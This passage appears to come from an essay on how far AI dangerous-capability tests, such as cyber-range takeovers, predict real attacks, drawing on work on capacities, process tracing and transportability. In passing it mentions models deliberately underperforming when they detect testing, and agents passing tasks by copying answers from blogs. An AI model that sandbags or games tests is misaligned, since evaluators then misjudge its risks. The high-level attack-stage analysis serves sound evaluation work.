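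Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a less clear case. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly leaves the ability in place and makes the model try less often, because a little further training can undo it and clever prompts can get around it. But they admit that their analysis has trouble with training so thorough that no prompt could make the model try. Most people would say that such a model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. One repair they consider is requiring that some action leading to success be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has a real probability of taking it.

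### From The Last Ones to a company's network

Cartwright's examples are schools and nutrition programmes, and Harding and Sharadin do not discuss cyber ranges, so using their ideas together to interpret The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, goes beyond what they wrote. Suppose an evaluator wants to know what Mythos Preview's three takeovers of this network in ten attempts imply about attacks on small companies.

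She first has to rule out that the model succeeded for reasons that would not apply elsewhere. It might have memorised a solution, picked up a hint in the instructions or found an unintended shortcut. Harding and Sharadin cite real cases. The language model BERT scored well on tests of logical inference largely by using three crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and it did worse on examples designed to defeat them. GPT-4 had largely memorised a public set of questions about cause and effect.

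On The Last Ones, the evaluator could rename the machines and reword the instructions. Neither change should matter to a model that is working out its attack. She could then move a stolen password to another machine, which should make such a model take a different route. A model that kept searching the old machine would probably be following a memorised solution.

If the successes survive these checks, she can attribute a capacity to the model. She should describe it no more broadly than the evidence supports, for example as "the capacity to carry a long chain of intrusion steps through to control of a small network". The 30% success rate is not part of the capacity. It also reflects the conditions AISI chose, so she can't assume it will be the same elsewhere.

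Next, she compares the conditions that helped or could have hindered the model on the range with those that a criminal would face:

| Condition | The Last Ones | A criminal attacking a small company |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the network | The model starts with it | The criminal has to gain it first |
| A route to full control | There is one | There may be none |
| Tools and supporting software | The evaluators supply them | The criminal has to build or obtain them |
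| Computing budget | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt | Whatever the criminal can afford |
| Instructions to attack | AISI gives them | The criminal gives them, if he can get past the safeguards |
| Active defenders | None | Varies from company to company |

The first five rows are support factors, and the last is an opposing contribution, like the magnet's pull on the pin. The criminal's skill affects several rows, since a novice may not know how to set up the tools or recover when the model gets stuck. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it, and leave the second question to other work. One of Cartwright's cases shows why this distinction matters. A project in Bangladesh taught mothers and other carers how to feed children better, after a similar project had done well in India. The carers learned more than carers elsewhere, but six years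 later malnutrition was as common in the project's areas as outside them. A novice might likewise learn a lot from a model and still be unable to carry out an attack.

The evaluator may conclude that a criminal who had the first five conditions in place could take over a small company's network with the model's help, unless defenders stopped him. Like AISI's "at least capable" verdict, this conclusion is conditional and doesn't estimate how often such attacks would succeed. To estimate that, she would need to know how common each condition is among criminals and companies. She would not have known to look this up if she had instead asked whether the range is "like" a company. She can learn much of it from ordinary intrusions that didn't involve the new model.

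### Why success is better evidence than failure

On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, "can" is easier to establish than "cannot" because success under one favourable set of background conditions is enough to show that a model can do something. Failure also has more possible explanations, since the model may lack the capacity, the test may have left out a support factor, or something may have opposed or masked the capacity. A model that deliberately does badly because it can tell it is being tested has not tried in their sense, so its failures are not evidence that it lacks the ability.

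Invented numbers show the size of the difference. Suppose that the evaluator thinks it 50% likely that a model has some capacity. If it does, it has a 60% chance of passing the test, because the test may lack a support factor. If it doesn't, it has a 1% chance of passing by luck or through a shortcut. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{capacity} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 0.98$$

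$$P(\text{capacity} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.99} \approx 0.29$$

A pass makes it nearly certain that the model has the capacity, but a failure still leaves a 29% chance that it does. A pass is this much more informative than a failure only if the test has few shortcuts. If a model without the capacity had a 30% chance of passing, a pass would raise the probability only to 67% and a failure would lower it to 36%, so the two results would be about equally informative.

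Evaluators can make a failure more informative by using better elicitation to raise the 60%. Harding and Sharadin suggest training the model a little further as a practical alternative to searching through prompts. If a model learns a task after very little extra training, it probably had most of the ability already.

### Estimating capacities from many tasks

Most tasks need several capacities at once, so a single failure rarely shows which one was missing. Suppose an agent in a simulated arena fails to reach a reward hidden behind a wall. It may not register that hidden objects still exist, may forget where the reward was, or may be bad at getting around walls. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris et al., 2023) separates such explanations by comparing tasks that make different demands. If the agent does well on other tasks that need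 a good memory and on others that need complex navigation, the most likely explanation is that it doesn't register that hidden objects still exist.

Burden and colleagues first write down how they expect the demands of a task and the abilities of an agent to combine. In their simpler study, the core of the model is roughly

$$P(\text{success}) \approx \sigma(\text{navigation} - \text{distance}) \times \sigma(\text{vision} - \text{smallness})$$

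where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and "distance" and "smallness" describe the reward. They multiply the two parts because good navigation is no use to an agent that can't see the reward. The full version also allows for where the reward is, a preference for turning left or right, and noise. A computer then finds the ability levels that best explain each agent's successes and failures.

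They tried this on 68 agents from a competition, using 69 tasks. To check the estimates, they repeatedly held back a fifth of the tasks and predicted the agents' results on them. For agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, their predictions were better than ones based on each agent's overall success rate.

An ability level of this kind is measured in the same units as a task's demands, so an evaluator can compare the two directly for a new task. AISI's 80% task-length estimate works much the same way, but it uses only one demand and holds only for "similar" tasks. If evaluators also had scales for other demands, such as how many machines an attack must pass through or how well hidden the weaknesses are, they could specify much of what "similar" means.

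The second study by Burden and colleagues shows how the method goes wrong. One team invented 30 artificial agents, and another had to work out their abilities from test results alone. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It missed the "fraudsters", which seemed to know that hidden objects still exist but followed simple rules, such as going to the place where the reward was last visible. It also misjudged an agent that could handle hidden objects only in tasks with cups. The team's model did not include the type of task, so the team attributed the agent's failures in other tasks to a general lack of the ability. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimating this ability was 0.28 across all agents, but 0.13 for the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the model.

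Some evidence suggests that measured capabilities help predict results in unfamiliar domains. In an experiment on models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) found that scores on capability tests helped predict the models' accuracy on other kinds of text, especially more distant kinds. However, models that scored higher on some capabilities sometimes did worse on other kinds of text.

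An evaluator can also intervene in a task to find the source of a failure. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, split ten image and video tasks into smaller steps and tested 12 leading models on them. For each step, they gave the model correct answers to the earlier steps, wrong answers or no answers. If correct answers fix a failure, the model can do the step and an earlier mistake caused the failure. If they don't, the model probably can't do the step.

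On steps that required reasoning, the models scored 0.41 without help and 0.72 when given correct earlier answers, so their apparent weakness in reasoning was largely due to earlier errors. On spatial and temporal steps, 72% to 75% of the errors remained even with correct earlier answers, so the models do seem to be weak there. But wrong earlier answers also improved the reasoning scores of 10 of the 12 models. Hu and colleagues suggest that even a wrong answer can give a model some structure to work with, so part of the gain from correct answers may also come from that structure.

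This method is not limited to images. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the office network on Cooling Tower. Evaluators could have started some runs inside the industrial section and given the model the necessary passwords. Success there would have shown that the obstacle was the office network, which a criminal with a stolen password might bypass.

### What a score is supposed to measure

All these methods depend on assumptions about how ability produces scores. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that most evaluators leave these assumptions unstated. They describe five theories, most of them from educational testing:

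| Theory | What it takes ability to be |
|---|---|
| Classical test theory | The average score, apart from random error |
| Item response theory | A hidden level that also reflects how hard and how informative each question is |
| Cognitive diagnosis | A list of skills, with each question needing certain ones |
| Bayesian skill networks | Skills that depend on one another |
| Response time models | Speed or effort as well as correctness |

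Jo and Wilson applied the first four theories to seven openly available language models on eight tasks. The first two mostly ranked the models in the same order but sometimes gave different estimates of a model's ability. One model had the same accuracy on two tasks, yet item response theory gave it a lower ability on the task with easier questions. The skill-based theories gave different explanations for the models' failures. Cognitive diagnosis attributed poor results on film recommendations to weak social reasoning. The skill network included general knowledge as a separate skill and attributed more of the failure to it, so it gave the models much higher scores for social reasoning.

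The Last Ones has the same ambiguity. If ability is the chance of taking over the whole network, Mythos Preview had some in April and Claude Opus 4.6 had shown none, which suggests a new kind of danger. If ability is the average number of steps completed, Mythos Preview completed 22 and Opus 4.6 completed 16, which suggests steady progress.

Jo and Wilson also warn that theories made for testing people treat mistakes as random, so that they cancel out over many questions. An AI model's mistakes depend systematically on the question's wording, the model's setup and the rest of the prompt. Repeating a test with the same wording doesn't remove this kind of error. Jo and Wilson want evaluators to publish a card stating what a higher score means, what structure they assume the tasks have, which conditions they varied or held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under other plausible theories.

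Some people would reply that a benchmark only has to predict real-world outcomes, whatever it measures. Jo and Wilson agree that performance in deployment is the final test, but they think a clear account of what a score measures makes mistakes easier to find. Such an account is especially useful where data on real outcomes are scarce, as they are for dangerous capabilities, though it can't replace the missing data.

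### Is the capacity stable?

The capacity approach still faces Steel's circle. To apply a capacity measured on a test range to a real company, an evaluator must know that the capacity makes the same contribution there. She cannot simply assume this or wait until the model attacks companies to find out.

Cartwright concedes much of this. She says that a result from one place is at best "a single rock" in the foundation for a claim about a stable tendency, and that nobody has a good systematic account of how to establish such a claim. She thinks that establishing one ultimately takes a theory. Physicists know that the earth still pulls on a pin rising toward a magnet because they can calculate the magnet's pull and subtract it. Nobody can yet subtract a security team's contribution from the outcome of an attack. Cartwright also stresses that the causal laws behind policies are often local.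 She gives the example of three toasters on sale in Oxford that did the same job, though she doubted that they had the same structure inside.

One reply is available for AI models but not for rats or toasters. Rats and people may have evolved different mechanisms, but the model that evaluators test and the one that a developer releases can have exactly the same parameters. The developer can check this without knowing anything about criminals or companies. The released model then has the same capacity as the tested one, as long as the developer doesn't update it after the test and nobody retrains a stolen copy. But this doesn't show that the capacity makes a stable contribution, because identical parameters guarantee the same behaviour only for the same inputs (and the same random choices), and a real network will give the model inputs that no range contained.

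Evaluators can gather evidence of stability without running the model on the target. They can run it on many safe networks that differ in size, software and defences, and check whether its success varies with the demands of the network as predicted. If it does, they have some reason to expect the same on a new network within that range of variation. The evidence gets weaker the further the target falls outside that range.

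The best reply applies specifically to misuse. A school authority has to make a policy work for the pupils it has, but a criminal can choose his victims. He can copy the evaluators' tools and prompts, and look for companies with weak defences and a network that he can already get into. In doing so, he helps make deployment resemble the test. To claim that the model could help someone carry out a serious attack, an evaluator only needs its contribution to be stable across enough companies for a determined criminal to find one. The capacity approach therefore gives fairly strong support to the claim that the model can help. It gives much weaker support to an estimate of how often attacks would succeed, because that depends on all the companies that criminals actually attack.

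### Are these powers real?

In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) considers it reasonable to credit a system with an unobservable capability if people agree on what the term means and the tests really measure it. He gives particular weight to whether the capability predicts results on other tests. A sceptic might say that "attack skill" is just another name for a high score. Burden discusses this worry as the fallacy of reification, which means treating an abstract idea as if it were a concrete thing. He does not think every such idea is a mistake, since gravity is not directly observable either but is a useful and well-supported idea.

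The fraudsters show that good predictions on familiar tasks are not always enough. A rule such as "go where the reward was last visible" works until someone moves the reward after hiding it. But for a dangerous capability, a crude trick can do as much harm as real understanding wherever it works. Harding and Sharadin make a related point about a man who uses a simple rule to sort genuine Ming vases from fakes. If the rule gives the right answer for every vase, they think it is fair to say he can tell the two apart.

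An evaluator therefore has to find the conditions under which a model would stop succeeding, which she can do without settling whether it has real attack skill or a collection of tricks. One way is to estimate the model's abilities and the demands of a new range, then publish a forecast of how the model will do there before anyone runs the test. A wrong forecast would show that the list of demands had left out something important. For an attack on a real company, the most likely omissions are where the company differs most from the range, such as the first break-in and the moment when someone notices the intruder.

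## Comparing test and deployment stage by stage

A cyber range and a real company differ more at some stages of an attack than at others. With Daniel Steel's comparative process tracing, a researcher compares them only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter, without working out the whole causal process in the target, here the company. *Models and mechanisms* argues that theories of capacities don't adequately explain how to extrapolate to a target that differs in relevant ways and is only partly known, and that Steel's method does better.

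### The procedure

*Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) quotes the method's two steps from Steel's book. The researcher first learns the mechanism in the test case by process tracing, reconstructing the path from cause to effect one stage at a time. Khosrowi describes this as looking for traces that should be present if a suspected mechanism is at work, and preferably absent otherwise. She then compares the test case with the target at the stages "in which the two are most likely to differ significantly". In a passage that Trott quotes, a difference is significant if it affects whether the claim the researcher wants to extrapolate is true in the target.

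She uses what people already know about similar cases to guess where such differences lie. For instance, toxicologists look closely at metabolism because they know that species often break down the same substance in different ways.

She can save more work by choosing a stage near the end of the chain. Khosrowi illustrates this with a chain from exposure to a toxin, $C$, to cancer, $Y$:

$$C \to X \to A \to Z \to B \to E \to Y$$

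Suppose that rats and people are most likely to differ at $Z$ and $E$, and that $E$ is a bottleneck: $C$ can affect $Y$ only through $E$. The researcher then needs to compare only $E$. If exposure changes $E$ in people as it does in rats, no difference at the earlier stages has stopped the effect. If it doesn't, something earlier has stopped it, and she can conclude this without finding out what.

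This takes only partial knowledge of the target. She learns from people that exposure changes $E$, and from rats that changes in $E$ lead to cancer. Neither finding alone would answer her question. But she must assume that the last link, from $E$ to $Y$, works the same way in both species, because comparing the species at $E$ does not test that link.

Khosrowi explains that Steel's method is also limited to claims of causal relevance. It can support the claim that the toxin affects whether people get cancer, but not a claim about how large the effect is. Like reasoning from capacities, it wouldn't show how often attacks with a model would succeed.

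### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and people

Steel's main example is the mould poison aflatoxin B1. *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1* (Eaton, Williams and Coulombe, 2025) traces its discovery to groundnut meal that sickened turkeys in 1960. Researchers soon found that sensitivity varied widely between species. Within a year, 70% of rainbow trout fed 8 parts per billion developed liver tumours. Rats also developed tumours, but a standard strain of laboratory mice developed none, even at 150,000 parts per billion.

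People who ate food contaminated with aflatoxin had high rates of liver cancer. But Khosrowi points out that many of them were also infected with hepatitis B, a leading cause of the same cancer, so the high rates alone did not show that aflatoxin was the cause. Researchers could not ethically test this by feeding aflatoxin to people. The relevance of the rat experiments depended on whether people process aflatoxin more like rats or more like mice.

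Aflatoxin B1 does little harm until the liver changes it. The main stages are these:

1. Activation. Liver enzymes turn the toxin into an epoxide, an unstable and highly reactive molecule.
2. Detoxification. Other enzymes attach the epoxide to glutathione, a protective substance, before it can do damage.
3. DNA damage. Epoxide that escapes binds to guanine, one of the four bases of DNA, and forms what chemists call an adduct.
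4. Mutation. Adducts can cause the cell to replace a guanine-cytosine pair with a thymine-adenine pair, as the review *Antigenotoxic Studies of Different Substances to Reduce the DNA Damage* explains.
5. Cancer. A mutation in a gene that controls growth can start a tumour.

According to Eaton and colleagues, mouse liver preparations form the epoxide nearly twice as fast as rat ones and about five times as fast as human ones. Someone who compared only this first stage would have wrongly concluded that mice are in the most danger.

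Mice are safe from aflatoxin mainly because of the second stage, detoxification. Eaton and colleagues report that detoxifying activity was 52 times as high in mice as in rats, and that mice had only 1.2% as much toxin bound to their DNA. Experimenters have also changed this stage directly. *NRF2 and the Ambiguous Consequences of Its Activation during Initiation* reports that mice without the gene for one detoxifying enzyme became sensitive to liver damage from aflatoxin, and that drugs that increased detoxifying enzymes in rats protected them from liver cancer.

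People resemble rats more than mice at this stage, and may be even less protected than rats. The European Food Safety Authority's *Risk assessment of aflatoxins in food* ranks mice first, rats second and humans last for how much of the epoxide they attach to glutathione. Trott also quotes Steel's evidence from a later stage, where the same kind of mutation appeared in living rats and in human cells in a dish. Steel concluded that the rat was a better guide to people than the mouse.

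More recent work suggests that mice owe their resistance to aflatoxin to several stages, where Steel emphasised one. In *Comparative metabolism of aflatoxin B1 in mouse, rat and human primary hepatocytes*, Gerdemann, Cramer and colleagues (2023) exposed liver cells from the three species to the toxin and followed them for 24 hours. They found about the same detoxification by glutathione in mouse and rat cells, and none in human cells. But the mouse cells broke down the toxin fastest, turned much of it into a less harmful product that the other cells barely made, and repaired their DNA quickly. This experiment doesn't refute the older results, because cells can change their behaviour once they leave the liver, as Eaton and colleagues warn.

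Both sets of results still show that mice end up with less DNA damage than rats. The advantage of comparing a stage near the end is that a researcher wouldn't have needed to know which earlier stage protected the mice. She would have ranked the two species correctly by comparing their DNA damage, as long as she measured it late enough to allow for repair.

Comparing how much damage occurs needs more care. Trott reports Steel's observation that people had more adducts than rats, which would make the effect in rats a lower bound on the effect in people. Trott notes that this compares human cells in a dish with cells in living rats, and that rat cells in a dish should be compared too. Gerdemann and colleagues did use rat cells in a dish and found especially high adduct levels in them, which doesn't support a lower bound.

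Comparing stages provided only part of the evidence that aflatoxin causes cancer in people. Khosrowi stresses how much other evidence there was, including studies in which exposed people had more liver cancer even after researchers allowed for hepatitis B. The comparison made it more credible that the toxin explained this pattern by showing that people lack the protection mice have.

### Whether the rats were needed

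Howick and colleagues think that Steel's example fails to escape the extrapolator's circle. Researchers had to study human material to show that rats and people were alike at the first two stages, and Howick and colleagues argue that this made the rat experiments redundant. They make the same objection about bottlenecks, since a researcher must study the target to find its bottlenecks and to learn whether the later stages are alike.

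They also complain that the human evidence came from laboratory samples and included no clinical outcomes. This second complaint undermines the first. The samples showed how people process aflatoxin, but if they did not show who got cancer, they could not have replaced the rat experiment, which showed that this kind of processing can end in a tumour.

So the rats seem to have been needed. But researchers still had to assume that damaged human liver cells turn into tumours much as damaged rat cells do. This is simple induction, the default assumption of likeness that Steel criticises, though it now covers only one step in the process. A sceptic can ask for evidence about that step too.

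### Dividing an attack into stages

Applying Steel's method to dangerous-capability evaluations is again a reconstruction, but dividing attacks into stages is already common in computer security. In 2011 the defence company Lockheed Martin published its "cyber kill chain", which divides an intrusion into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, adapts this idea to AI. They analysed more than 12,000 real cases of people using or trying to use AI in cyberattacks, and grouped them into seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware and denial of service. They then looked for stages where human attackers need substantial resources and AI could greatly reduce that need, and built 50 test challenges covering the attack chain. They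 found that earlier evaluations had often neglected evasion (hiding the attack) and persistence (keeping access to a system over time).

They call a stage a bottleneck if it takes a lot of effort. Steel uses the word for a stage that every influence on the outcome must pass through, however much effort it takes. Writing a convincing email could take most of an attacker's time, for example, but it isn't a bottleneck in Steel's sense if he could get in with a stolen password instead.

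The DeepMind framework helps with the regress because it uses real cases to choose what to test, which builds some knowledge of deployment into the evaluation. But those cases involved earlier AI models, which may have been useless at stages where a new model is strong. The tests also go out of date quickly. In 2025 DeepMind concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and the following year models completed AISI's hardest ranges.

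OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) also divides the process into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Participants answered written questions about each stage, some with a model's help and some with only the internet. Real biological attacks are so rare that evaluators can learn little from them about typical success rates. Evaluators can learn more about the stages that resemble ordinary laboratory work by having people do harmless versions of them, as a randomised trial has done with novices.

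Cyberattacks offer more to compare. With an attack on a small company divided into four broad stages, the evidence might look like this:

| Stage | What real cases can show | What they can't show before release |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a way in | How past intruders got in | Whether the new model finds openings that they missed |
| Taking over a first machine | How long companies leave known weaknesses unrepaired | How well the model copes with unfamiliar software |
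| Spreading without being shut out | How quickly companies notice and remove intruders | Whether the model is faster or easier to detect than a person |
| Causing the damage | How often intruders reach their goal, and how well companies recover | Whether the model's users can exploit the access it gives them |

An evaluator following Steel would compare the third stage first, because a significant difference is most likely there. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network, has no active defenders, while most companies have some.

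She can't observe stages near the end of the chain for the new model, such as how often attackers gain full control of a network, until someone has used it against a company. Looking at a late stage would otherwise save effort, because it would cover differences in software, passwords and staff all at once. Toxicologists got around the same difficulty by adding the toxin to human liver cells in a dish. The nearest equivalent is to let the model attack an exact copy of a company's network. A copy would reproduce the company's software and settings, so it could reveal differences at the technical stages, but it would not include staff going about their normal work. For the stage that depends on staff, she has to rely on evidence from other intruders.

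### Reading the stages from run logs

To compare stages, she first needs to know what happened at each one during the test. She can learn this from a run log, but not from a final score of pass or fail. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the instructions, tools and settings that the model receives. The execution is everything the model writes and does, and the responses it gets from its surroundings. The outputs are its final submission and the grading.

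The evaluator can use such logs to calculate a success rate for each stage. Before the test, she chooses an event to mark the end of each stage, such as the model's first command on a second machine. She then counts how many runs reach each event. Suppose that out of 1,000 runs, the model finds a way in on 900, takes over a machine on 720 of those, spreads through the network on 648 and causes the damage on 583. Dividing each count by the one before gives rates of about 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9.

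With only ten runs, perhaps six would reach the last stage, so she would have very little evidence about it. She could start extra runs partway through the attack, but their starting position might be tidier than the one the model would have reached on its own.

Logs also show how a model got through a stage. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that solved cybersecurity challenges by finding the answers in online blogs, and coding agents that copied the solution from later versions of the project. These runs count as successes, but they skipped the stages the test was supposed to measure. Other logs show that a score is too low. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failures. On a test of airline customer service, Kirgis and colleagues found that flawed and ambiguous tasks led evaluators to underestimate the agents' performance by nearly 50% on a measure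 that requires success in all five attempts.

Evaluators can sometimes tell from a log that one stage is holding back everything else. Web-browsing agents, for example, have improved at many things but still got stuck on pop-up windows and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors. An average score would not show that removing these obstacles might suddenly make the agents much more useful.

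This makes the first step of Steel's method easier for AI than for toxicology, because the evaluator has a record of nearly every action on the range, while a toxicologist has to infer most of what happens inside a rat. It helps much less with the second step. A log may show that the model set off forty alarms on its way through the network, which is a good reason to study how companies respond to alarms, but it can't show whether anyone at a real company would have been watching. Kirgis and colleagues argue that log analysis is necessary for trustworthy evaluation, but they don't claim that it is sufficient.

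### A worked example

The four invented rates can be combined into an estimate for the whole attack. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the chances of getting through each stage after completing the ones before it, then

$$P = p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4 = 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.58$$

This is the rate at which whole attacks succeeded on the range. It holds for further attempts under the same conditions if the runs are representative. If the evaluator had measured the stages separately, she would also need to assume that success at one stage does not depend on how the model completed the one before. For example, a model that enters a network noisily may be less likely to succeed at the next stage than one that enters quietly.

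Now suppose that companies have defenders, and that evidence from real intrusions suggests a rate of 0.3 at the third stage. Replacing that one number gives

$$P = 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.9 \approx 0.19$$

The estimate of 0.19 depends on two more assumptions. The first is that a figure based on human intruders applies to the model, which may work faster or be easier to detect. The second is that the other three rates stay the same. Defenders who fail to stop an intruder at the third stage might still interfere at the fourth, which would make 0.19 too high. But the attacks that get past them may be the stealthiest, and may do better than average afterwards.

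The evaluator can use the same arithmetic to decide which stage most needs study. If she knows only that the third rate is between 0.1 and 0.9, the chance of a complete attack could be from about 0.06 to 0.58. If the first rate is between 0.85 and 0.95 and the others stay at their test values, the chance ranges only from 0.55 to 0.62. Better evidence about defenders would therefore narrow her estimate far more than better evidence about how attackers find a way in.

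If a criminal makes ten independent attempts, each with a 19% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - 0.194)^{10} \approx 0.88$$

The 88% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. If three companies in ten have defences that never stop the model at the third stage, and the other seven always stop it there, the average success rate at that stage is still 0.3. A criminal who attacks ten companies at random still has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. But if he attacks the same company ten times, his chance is only about 30%, because seven companies in ten will stop him every time. He would also have to afford ten attempts and avoid being jailed before he finished them.

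A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore needs to know which question the evaluator is answering. A single company might care most about the 19% or the 30%, while a government worried about any successful attack should care about the 88%.

### When more work goes in than comes out

In this example, doubling the number of attacks that begin would double the number that succeed, but real processes often aren't proportional. *AI boosts worker productivity*, from MIT Sloan, describes a study of AI's effect on software development by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026). AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, without a corresponding increase in downloads.

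The 180% is an upper figure, so the two numbers may not describe the same developers. If they did, 2.8 times as much activity would have produced 1.3 times as many releases, and releases per unit of activity would have fallen by more than half, perhaps because people still had to review the code, test it and decide what to publish, and had little more time for this than before. Some of the extra activity may also have been small changes that were never going to become separate releases.

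Either way, someone who had tested AI only on writing code would have greatly overestimated how much more software people would get. A later stage's success rate can fall because an earlier stage has become so productive. A criminal group could hit the same kind of limit if a model gave it access to more companies than its members had time to exploit. An evaluator can't find this limit by running the model on one range at a time, because it appears only when the same people have to handle many attacks at once.

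### Mechanisms that people misunderstand

Howick and colleagues object more broadly that researchers often think they understand a mechanism when they don't. Doctors once gave certain heart patients drugs that suppress irregular beats, because they reasonably believed that fewer irregular beats would mean fewer sudden deaths. But the drugs also set off another mechanism that nobody suspected. A trial randomly assigned 1,827 patients who had survived a heart attack to one of these drugs or a placebo. Within ten months, 4.5% of the patients on two of the drugs had died of cardiac arrest or an irregular heartbeat, compared with 1.2% of those on the placebo.

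A researcher who had treated irregular beats as Steel's bottleneck would have found the comparison reassuring for the wrong reason. Howick and colleagues ask how a researcher can know that she has found the real bottleneck and that no influence bypasses it. Steel's method has no general test for this.

They also doubt that findings about a single stage still hold when the stages work together. St John's wort, a herbal remedy, makes certain liver enzymes more active in the laboratory, and these enzymes break down many steroids. But a clinical study found no drop in the steroids it measured, presumably because the body compensated. A model might likewise succeed at a stage when evaluators test that stage alone, but fail at it when the model has to remember what it did in the three stages before.

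These are good reasons to distrust a reassuring comparison, but knowledge of mechanisms can still help identify problems. Howick and colleagues give the example of benoxaprofen, a drug that worked well in trials on people aged 18 to 65 and then killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks down benoxaprofen, and frail elderly people have weaker livers, so doctors should have suspected a problem even without a complete theory of the drug. Similarly, an evaluator who knows that a range has no defenders can warn against treating its success rate as a forecast, even if she can't say what the right forecast is.

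### Differences that nobody lists

She can compare only the stages she has thought of, and it is easy to miss one. The nutrition project in Bangladesh failed after a similar one had worked in India, and Howick and colleagues describe two explanations that investigators found afterwards. Families often substituted the extra food for other meals or gave it to someone else. The project also taught mothers, but in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, and in many households the mother-in-law was in charge. A planner whose chain ran from "the mother learns what to feed her child" to "the child eats better" would have left out the stage where the project failed.

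Adding the missing stage doesn't always solve the problem. Howick and colleagues imagine that planners respond by giving food directly and only to mothers, whose resentful relatives then mistreat them. Trott discusses a real case from Steel's book in which an intervention changed the chain itself. An irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year and at first made most people better off. But farmers now had to harvest quickly, so landowners began to rent machines, and poor villagers lost the wages they had earned by harvesting.

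Releasing a capable AI model could have effects of this kind. Companies might respond by hiring more security staff or using the model to find their own weaknesses, while criminals might share tools that make attacks easier. Success rates measured in last year's intrusions would then come from a chain that no longer exists. The best partial remedy is to compare stages again as conditions change and to search reports of real intrusions for steps missing from the list. This will catch differences that have already appeared somewhere, but not entirely new ones.

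### Routes around the tested stage

The possibility of another route to harm matters most when evaluators conclude that a model is safe because it failed a test. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind such claims. Evaluators usually think of a way a model could cause harm, design a safe proxy task to stand in for the dangerous one, and see whether the model can do the proxy task. If it can't, they infer that it can't do the dangerous task either. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this follows only if success at the proxy task is necessary for success at the dangerous one. If there is another way to cause the harm, the model could fail the test and still be dangerous.

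Suppose a model always fails to spread through a defended network. The formula then puts the chance of a complete attack at zero. But suppose the company keeps its important files on the first machine a criminal takes over, so he can cause serious damage without spreading further, and this works one time in five. The true chance of serious damage is then at least 20%, and measuring the spreading stage more accurately would not reveal this.

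One response is to choose stages that the harm requires, not just stages that attackers usually go through. Anyone stealing a company's data has to get it out of the company, whatever route they took to reach it. Later stages are more likely to be necessary because different routes lead to them. But a stage that covers every possible route is hard to test. "Getting the data out somehow" includes methods that no evaluator has thought of, and a model that fails at the five methods tested may succeed at a sixth.

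Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators might justify the assumption for misuse by people, if they understand the possible routes as well as the criminals do. They see no clear way to justify it for AI systems that act on their own, which may find routes that no human would consider and that don't require the tested skill. For the same reason, they doubt that developers can rely on warning signs in weaker models. A simple skill gives advance warning of a dangerous one only if models must acquire the simple skill first, and researchers don't yet understand how capabilities develop well enough to be sure that they must.

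They propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify such assumptions, have outside experts review them, and stop development if the justification is inadequate. In a stage-by-stage comparison, a developer would have to list the routes it had considered, explain why every harmful route includes the stage at which the model failed, and give the source of every success rate that did not come from the test.

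## Adjusting for known differences and bounding unknown ones

After listing the differences between a test and deployment, an evaluator can handle each one according to how much she knows about it. If she has measured a difference, she can correct the result for it. If she knows only that it makes the test easier than deployment, or harder, she can treat the result as a ceiling or a floor. For some differences, she won't know whether they make the test easier or harder.

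### Correcting for a measured difference

In *External Validity*, the computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) work out when such a correction gives the right answer. They complain that most writing on the subject lists threats, meaning ways a result might fail to carry over, but rarely states the assumptions under which it would carry over. Stated assumptions attract criticism, they say, so researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

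Their remedy is the selection diagram. A researcher starts with an ordinary causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it directly affects. She then adds a square with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism might differ between the study and the target. Where she leaves out a square, she assumes that the mechanism is the same in both. If every variable had a square, she would have no reason to think that the two settings shared any mechanism, and she could not apply any of the study's findings to the target.

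Pearl and Bareinboim's example is a trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment for each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so a square points to age. No square points to the outcome, because the researcher assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. She can then predict the effect in New York by weighting the results for each age group by New York's ages:

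$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

$P$ stands for probabilities in the study and $P^*$ for probabilities in the target. The outcome is $y$, and $do(x)$ means that someone set the treatment to $x$, as in an experiment, instead of observing who took it. The characteristic that differs is $z$, here age, and the sum runs over all its values.

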